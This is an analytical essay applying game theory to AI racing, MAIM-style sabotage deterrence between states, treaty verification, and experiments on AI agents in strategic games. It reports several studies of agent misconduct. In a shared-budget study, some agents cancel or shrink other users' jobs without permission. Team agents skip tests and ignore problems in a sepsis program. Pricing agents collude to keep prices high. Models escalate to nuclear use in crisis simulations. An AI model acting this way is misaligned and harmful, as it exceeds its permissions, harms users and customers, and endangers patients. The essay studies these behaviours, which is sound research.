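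A commercial motive should also make leading companies more likely than followers to support a slowdown, because it protects whoever is ahead. Zuckerberg's opposition fits this, since Berkowitz does not count Meta among the four biggest AI labs. Musk's support fits less well, unless he expected the slowdown to constrain his rivals more than his own company.

Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to build superintelligence and one to set an example on safety, and that its rivals copy both. This would be a poor trade if, as he believes, the best safety practices are still badly inadequate. In the experiment, people tended to repeat their rival's last move whether it was safe or unsafe, so a company that leads on both speed and caution could make its rivals either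 faster or more cautious.

This comparison applies all three explanations to events that have already happened, so they share the weakness of the simulation that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to their data. But they lead to different predictions. Suppose that in January a rival releases a clearly better model before Anthropic is satisfied with its safety work. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic starts training at once. If the delay was commercial strategy, Anthropic continues it only while it does little harm to its business. If pacing is an equilibrium that companies are moving towards, rivals that can verify the delay should start delaying their own training runs. Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, so its rivals have had only a few days to respond.

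## Deterrence and arms control between states over AI

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. How far companies can slow down therefore depends partly on what each government expects of the other. According to one equilibrium argument, states will hold back because their rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance. According to another, no agreement to limit AI can last, because each side gains by cheating.

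### Restraint through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the first argument and calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The argument has four steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it.
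2. A state that saw such a project coming would therefore try to disable it.
3. The attempt would probably work, because AI projects are easier to attack than to protect.
4. Every state knows this, so none gains by starting such a project.

The third step relies on an escalating series of possible attacks. A state's spies find out what the rival is building, and then insiders or hackers covertly sabotage its training runs. If that fails, the state can openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the building, or threaten something else the rival values. Burying a data centre could make it take three to five times as long to build and raise its cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM is already the default and that states need only recognise their position, without signing a treaty.

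Suppose a state would gain 100 by completing its project and lose 20 if a rival disabled it. If p is the chance that a rival disables it, the state holds back when 20p is more than 100(1 − p), which means p must be above 83 per cent. To disable the project, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to attack and succeed. If each of these has a 90 per cent chance, p is only 73 per cent and the project goes ahead. A bigger prize would require a higher p.

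### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, because one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would expose most AI companies. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show that the people inside have found a better algorithm. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate Anthropic's speedup. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information.

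Security is a further difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM largely requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet insecure enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to protect the model from theft. Such precautions are sensible, but they also weaken the threat of sabotage that is supposed to restrain everyone.

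States also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. In their example, developers make 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish recursion from today's AI-assisted research, but assisted research can gradually turn into recursion. METR already attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI.

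David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues for drawing the line earlier, since a state that waits for recursion may have too little time to respond. But an earlier line covers more ordinary commercial work, and a rival is less likely to risk a war to stop that. A vague line can deter, as vague nuclear threats sometimes have, but it makes it easier for a developer to advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

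### Whether sabotage works, and where it leads

The MAIM paper's main precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret with many more people. Attacks like these can delay a programme without ending it. An AI developer could recover from some attacks quickly by restarting from a saved copy of its model, but damage to chips or power supplies could take months to repair. Repeated sabotage could still hold a project back if each attack delayed it for longer than the attacker needed to prepare the next.

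Hendrycks and colleagues say deterrence requires each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. But they favour cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may mistake an attack for a bug. A developer who makes that mistake doesn't learn that its rival is willing to attack, so the attack delays the project without deterring the next one.

An open attack could start a war. Suppose a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster or takeover that the threatened state counts as a loss of 1,000, and sabotage would prevent this 70 per cent of the time. Sabotage then reduces the expected loss by 70. If it carries a 5 per cent risk of a war that the state also counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from war is only 50, so the threat to attack is credible. If the risk of war is 10 per cent, that loss rises to 100 and the threat is a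 bluff. No government could estimate either risk precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A state can retaliate after an unmistakable nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, on uncertain evidence. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states would have the visibility, tools or clear thresholds to make MAIM stable.

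The argument first assumes that no great power would tolerate a rival's decisive lead. That belief makes the threat of sabotage credible, but it can also make war more likely. In Fearon's work on war, fear of a rising rival is itself a reason to fight, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing for much the same reason.

To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments explain in advance how their attacks would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also suggest agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable to attack and lasted 30 years before the United States withdrew. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Even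 if MAIM is better than the alternatives, as that title claims, it could still fail often.

The argument shows that a standoff could be an equilibrium if the threats were visible, credible and effective. Calling a standoff the default outcome is a forecast, and a few years without known attacks wouldn't confirm it. States might be holding back out of fear, but perhaps no project has come close to provoking an attack, or attacks have stayed secret.

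### When cheating on an agreement pays

The argument against arms control starts from a simple condition. Suppose a state would gain G by secretly breaking an agreement, inspectors would catch it with probability p, and it would then lose L. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

G ≤ pL.

If a state would gain 10 by cheating on a treaty and lose 40 if caught, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to offset the gain. If the state believes the gain is 100, even certain detection is not enough, because the loss is still only 40. Two analysts who agree about inspections and penalties can therefore disagree about whether a treaty could work, because they have different views of how much a state would gain by cheating.

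The condition assumes that a cheater keeps its gain after it is caught. That may be true of a state that has already built superintelligence. If inspectors catch it early enough to stop the project, it loses the gain as well, and the condition becomes (1 − p)G ≤ pL, or p ≥ G/(G + L). These are the detection rates needed when L is 40:

| Believed gain | Cheater keeps the gain | Cheater loses the gain |
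|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 20% |
| 30 | 75% | 43% |
| 100 | Impossible | 71% |
| 1,000 | Impossible | 96% |

Early detection can therefore save an agreement that no later punishment could. Sabotage might be one way to remove the gain from cheating, so MAIM and arms control could support each other. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that states will break AI treaties unless the treaties are backed by force.

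A state's beliefs about the danger of AI matter as much to deterrence as its beliefs about the prize. Suppose a state values winning at 100 but sees a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the AI (the figure Roussel and colleagues use), which it rates as a loss of 500. Cheating is then worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 500 = 10, and a 25 per cent detection rate is again enough to deter it.

A state may also cheat out of fear. If it suspects its rival of secret work, it has more reason to cheat, because complying could mean holding back alone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to undo any moratorium without verification, especially since militaries want some of the capabilities that a moratorium would treat as hazards, such as hacking. Inspections therefore have to reassure each state that its rival is complying, as well as deter cheating.

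### The nuclear and biological records

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

Kennedy's point prediction was badly wrong, but he made it conditional ("unless we are successful") while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. A warning can't be scored like an ordinary forecast if it helps people prevent what it describes. The record is stronger evidence against the general argument that every state able to build the bomb would do so because its rivals might, since dozens of capable states did not.

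The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is only part of the reason. American protection made a bomb less useful to West Germany and Japan, and American pressure meant that South Korea and Taiwan had more to lose by pursuing one. In the compliance condition, G was lower and L higher than Kennedy had feared.

Two failures show the limits of inspections. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea's programme was already known when the country left the treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb three years later. Its leaders apparently valued the weapon more than anything other states were prepared to take away.

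The Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The treaty took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989, revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

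The compliance condition explains this case well, since proof was unlikely and the penalty small. Fear may also have contributed. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating. President Nixon had in fact ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the treaty gave the Soviets no way to check.

The Soviet Union also broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. A radar that size is hard to hide, whereas a laboratory that makes anthrax can look like one that makes vaccines. Large AI data centres are as visible as the radar, but nobody can tell from outside what they are computing.

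A good record of compliance can be weak evidence that treaties restrain states. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply because their treaties require little they would not have done anyway. A treaty to limit superintelligence would require much more, at least of governments that expect large gains from building it.

### Checking limits on AI

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips, because training a leading model takes many thousands of them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check snapshots from a sample of chips against those records.

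Inspectors can detect a secret run by checking a small sample of a country's declared chips. If the run uses 1 per cent of those chips, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided the snapshots are genuine. But they will find nothing if the run uses undeclared chips, the same problem inspectors faced in Iraq.

Inspectors need to know where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest licences that record every sale, and chips that work out their own location from signal delays. The location would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to show that a chip has left the country but not to find a hidden data centre. A state that makes its own chips could also leave out the tracking. Export controls may worsen this problem by giving China more reason to develop its own chips.

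*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods of detecting violations. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each method had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it about 88 per cent of the time. In practice, one well-hidden site might evade several methods at once. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually use these methods to verify compliance with rules for large-scale AI, but some of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

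Inspectors at an AI facility might steal its secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system that examines code on site and reports only whether the facility is complying. Both governments would have to trust that system, which could be hard while each suspects the other of sabotage.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. By the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two governments had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both governments,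 except that the US statement uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

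Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions that week, including on computing power that Chinese organisations rent abroad. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

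The alert channel doesn't limit anyone's AI, so there is little to gain by breaking the agreement, although a government might hide an incident that made it look weak. The channel could still help if a data centre failed and its owner suspected sabotage. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. This is an encouraging precedent, but outsiders could detect a test in the atmosphere, and the two governments had already been negotiating a ban for years.

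The military pledge is harder to check. Neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and a foreign government can't easily see whether a person approved a strike. With p close to zero, the pledge will hold only while each side sees little advantage in breaking it. That may be the case, since commanders have their own reasons to stay in control. But in a crisis, a government might think its human decision-makers were too slow.

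### Is the competition a prisoner's dilemma?

If the winner of an AI race would dominate, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. American policy statements often reflect this view. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Bessent says American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Roussel and colleagues report that critics of a moratorium point to China's Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

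In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the two countries' payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in only one of four possible "worlds". Which world they are in depends partly on how bad their leaders think losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that this fear is growing. Greater fear should make restraint more likely, but the polls measure public opinion, and a few leaders make the decision.

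Winning a race to superintelligence may also bring a smaller advantage than slogans suggest. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent, and other analysts' view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified if a rival were certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible.

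The United States and China also deal with each other repeatedly over trade, chips and AI, which can sustain cooperation as long as both expect the relationship to continue. But a government that thinks superintelligence will bring permanent dominance sees the AI race as possibly the last round. Doubts about whether superintelligence will bring such dominance therefore support restraint, because they reduce the gain from cheating and give both sides a reason to care about future dealings.

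The autumn's agreements fit either view, because both governments gave up little by signing them. If both kept to a training limit that inspectors could check, even while it slowed them down, that would be strong evidence against a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If they refused such a limit, the reason could be the payoffs, but it could also be distrust or the lack of proven ways to verify compliance.

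## Whether AI agents will behave as equilibrium predicts

Martin Shubik doubted game theory partly because it assumes perfect calculators whose goals never change. That assumption fits heads of government badly, but it could fit AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal over many steps, fairly well. An agent can work through far more possibilities than a person, and its developer can try to give it a stable goal. Other agents may also be able to read its code and see what it will do. If agents take over more bargaining and planning, equilibrium predictions might start to succeed where they have failed for people.

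### Why equilibrium was enough for poker

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with an equilibrium strategy doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. Someone who shows heads half the time in matching pennies breaks even on average against anybody. Every two-player zero-sum game has a value, v, which is player 1's average winnings in equilibrium. Any equilibrium strategy for player 1 guarantees at least v on average. If player 2 had a reply that pushed player 1 below v, player 2 would gain by switching to it, so the original strategies would not be an equilibrium. It doesn't matter if the two players have different equilibria in mind, because each player's guarantee holds against every strategy.

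Two-player poker is a huge game of this type. A program can approach an equilibrium through self-play, in which it plays against itself and gradually drops choices that do badly, without ever seeing a person play. In 2015 researchers essentially solved one form of two-player Texas hold'em, and in 2017 a program called Libratus beat top professionals at a more complicated form. These results are weak evidence that equilibrium predicts how people play, because the guarantee holds however the opponent plays, so the programs don't have to predict anyone.

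The guarantee fails when players can gain by cooperating. Hunting stag is an equilibrium strategy in the stag hunt, but it earns nothing if the other player hunts hare. Two copies of a program might learn to hunt stag together and then fail with a partner that learned a different strategy. More computation wouldn't help, because the payoffs don't determine which strategy the partner learned.

A program that searches for an equilibrium can fail to outplay people, as one did in Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players move armies around Europe and can hardly win without helping each other. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a version without messages, where players can signal only through their moves. An earlier program, DORA, had learned entirely by self-play and searched for an equilibrium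 on every turn. It was superhuman at a two-player version of the game, but in a tournament of the full game, against six people at a time, it scored 13 per cent. An average player would score about 14 per cent.

The new program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from the moves people make. It maximised

expected payoff − w × (distance from human play),

where w is the size of the penalty. With a standard measure of distance, the probability of choosing move a is then proportional to

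h(a) × exp(expected payoff of a / w),

where h(a) is the estimated probability that a person would choose it. Suppose people choose move X 90 per cent of the time and move Y 10 per cent, and Y is worth 0.1 more. If w is 0.1, the program chooses Y 23 per cent of the time. If w is 0.01, it nearly always does. When h is the same for every move, this is the quantal response formula.

Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27 and 26 per cent and ranked first and third among the players with at least five games. A simpler program, which had learned the best reply to imitations of human players, scored 23 per cent. Each program played only about 50 games, so these differences are within the margin of error, and much of the improvement over DORA may come just from knowing how people play. An AI agent that deals well with people will probably have learned their conventions too, and an analyst who works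 only from the payoffs won't know what those conventions are.

### Language models in simple games

Most AI agents in 2026 are built on language models, which learn from human writing before their developers train them further. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and other models of its generation in repeated games against each other, simple programmed strategies and people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination.

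In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected in every later round once the other player had defected. The threat of this response can sustain cooperation in the folk theorem, but it also means that a single mistake can end cooperation permanently. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 failed to alternate between the two choices, even when its partner was already doing so. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

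GPT-4's choices also depended on the story presented with the payoffs. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 faced a one-off prisoner's dilemma with a friend. GPT-4's reasoning was that it should cooperate because there would be no later chance to repair the friendship. In equilibrium reasoning, the lack of later rounds is a reason to defect.

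These results are for a model from 2023. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models on the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to volunteers. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the players chose unsafe work in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 |
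| Claude Opus 5 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 |
| People | 56 |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 |

The simulation of players who copy success predicts unsafe work 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk of a setback is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60, and 2 per cent when it is 90. Claude Opus 5 also switched sharply, from working unsafely in almost every round at the lowest risk to almost never doing so at the highest. But it worked unsafely in only a third of rounds overall, which suggests that it was already working safely at 60 per cent, where the simulation predicts unsafe work.

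That would suit a pair of identical players. Two companies that always work unsafely do slightly better than two that always work safely when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but much worse when it is 60 per cent. Opus 5 may therefore have chosen as if its rival would act the same way, although caution about losing everything would have led to the same choices.

The experiment also suggests that an AI agent's goals depend on its prompt. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing how the company's executive felt about risk. Changing that description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer or user can therefore set an agent's goals quite easily, but anyone trying to predict the agent's behavior has to know what the prompt contains, because two agents built on the same model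 could have completely different payoffs.

Sensible-looking moves don't show that a model has followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but reconstructed the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. It was right about how a round would change that state 22 per cent of the time, and about expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. A model that can't track who is ahead can't be reasoning its way to an equilibrium. The researchers reported this test only for Qwen2.5-7B, and the best models of late 2026 can presumably do the arithmetic.

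### Prices and threats

Pricing programs have learned to cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each program learned by trial and error to raise its own profit, and the two couldn't communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

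Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 also reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, without being told to collude. Small changes in how the prompt described the pursuit of profit affected how high the prices went.

An equilibrium of the one-off pricing game is a poor predictor of these high prices. The folk theorem allows them, since each seller can punish the other for undercutting, but it also allows competitive prices. The high prices might not be an equilibrium at all, because a program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that undercutting pays. A competition authority would have to test the actual programs to find out.

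In simulated nuclear crises, behavior depended heavily on which model was playing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

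At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models. It escalated much further in games with a deadline and won six of eight. The deterrence condition predicts the direction of this change. As a deadline approaches, leaving things as they are becomes worth less to the losing side, so the same threat deters it less. But an analyst couldn't have used the condition to predict how far GPT-5.2 would escalate. Payne also notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

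In one scenario about defending an alliance, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. An analyst who knew only the scenario's rules would have had to make the same forecast for both games.

These games are poor evidence about how an AI system would advise a real government. The models faced no real consequences, and the instructions gave the leaders personalities, including a reputation for unpredictability. Payne describes two earlier studies from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the escalation rates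 are now mainly of historical interest.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that will choose on their behalf, and each program can read the other before it chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both suspects submit a program that stays silent if the other program is identical to it and testifies otherwise. The two programs match, so both suspects stay silent and get 2 each. Anyone who submits a different program gets at most 1, because the other program then testifies. Mutual silence is therefore an equilibrium even though the suspects play only once.

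Two programs that always testify are also an equilibrium. In general, when programs can read each other's code, many outcomes can be equilibria, much as in the folk theorem for repeated games. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but it also gives a forecaster more outcomes to choose between.

The rule above also fails if the two programs differ by a single space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust rule in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program stays silent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, and they always end up silent, even if different people wrote them. A program that always testifies gets 1 + 2ε on average against this rule, which is less than the 2 from mutual silence as long as ε is below one half.

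Language models are much harder to read than these short programs. A model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably predict from them what the model will do. The other side would also need the agent's prompt, and proof that the agent uses the model and prompt that were disclosed.

Two agents built on the same model can each guess what the other will do from what it is inclined to do itself. Suppose two such agents are the suspects, and each thinks they will make the same choice with probability m. Each agent's expected payoff is then 2m if it stays silent and m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m if it testifies, so staying silent looks better if m is above 75 per cent. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

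Equilibrium analysis holds the other player's choice fixed, which rules out treating an agent's own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. Whoever is right, a forecaster should expect two copies with the same prompt to make the same choice more often than two unrelated players would.

### When every agent has the same idea

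Agents that all make the same choice do worse when they need to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulation in which each agent had to finish one job on either of two servers. Nine agents remained in the final round. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could finish six jobs, and server B could finish two. The agents all received the same prompt, which included a record showing that server A was working again.

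With four of the five models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, all or nearly all the agents chose A. Six jobs got done and B sat idle. This is not an equilibrium, because an agent that joins eight others at A has a six in nine chance of success but would be certain to succeed at B.

Seven agents at A and two at B would be an equilibrium, and would finish eight jobs. But there are 36 ways to pick the two, and agents with identical prompts have no way to tell which of them should choose B. They could instead each choose A with probability 0.81, a mixed equilibrium in which the group would finish 7.3 jobs on average. The agents didn't know how many others remained, which might explain their choices, but agents built on Claude Haiku 5.5 all still chose A when they were told.

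The researchers then gave each agent a number, without saying what it was for. When the nine numbers were different, agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs on average, up from 6. When all nine agents got the same number, they finished only 5.1, because sometimes nearly the whole group moved to B together. Agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also did best with different numbers, but those built on Haiku ignored their numbers.

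People handle a similar problem well in market-entry games, where the number of entrants soon approaches the market's capacity. Their habits and guesses differ without anyone arranging it. In another of the simulations, 16 agents built on GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 went to server A, the ten that A turned away all switched to server B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A.

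Copies of one model therefore can't stand in for the large population in Nash's mass-action interpretation. A thousand agents with the same model and prompt are closer to one player repeating the same habits a thousand times. Forecasts made by having a model act out a dispute hundreds of times have the same problem, because extra runs won't average out a mistake the model makes in every run.

### Agents with different users, and agents on one team

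Agents that work for different people at least have different instructions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for the single agent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

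A simple game-theoretic model of a shared budget predicts that each agent will take too much. Some agents behaved that way. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But many agents did nothing, even for their own users, whereas selfish agents would at least have submitted their own jobs. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 per cent in the smallest teams to 25 per cent in the largest.

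Other failures had little to do with incentives. When agents arranged group meals and trips, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it often didn't arrive in time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams, both with and without a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The order reflected the request in 73 per cent of reruns with the rule and 46 per cent without it.

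*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) removed the conflict of interest by giving a manager agent and eight coding agents, all built on the same Claude model, shared goals. In one task they wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient on average.

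A single agent given this task put more weight on catching cases than a team did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. These differences statistically accounted for most of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

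If every agent on the team had shared the single agent's priorities, any of them could have done better by fixing the program, so leaving it unfixed would not have been an equilibrium. Splitting up the work seems to have changed what each agent treated as its goal. An analyst therefore can't take the preferences an agent shows when working alone and use them as its payoffs in a model of a team.

### What to expect from newer models

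Some of the older failures were calculation errors, and better models should make fewer of them. A late-2026 model is much less likely than Qwen2.5-7B to lose track of a race. It may also predict a rival's moves better, which would help in games with one clear equilibrium.

Newer results are less encouraging on a different problem, choosing among several equilibria. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 crowded onto one server even though both had time to reason before answering. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend with capability across five Claude models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 percentage points, on a news recommendation task.

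Model updates also make AI agents' behavior harder to forecast. Successive models from the same company have differed greatly in how often they cooperate, with some cooperating more than their predecessors and others less. People's habits in the ultimatum game have changed little since 1982, so an old experiment is still a useful guide to them. But a developer can replace the model behind millions of agents overnight, and a forecast based on the previous model may then be wrong about all of them.
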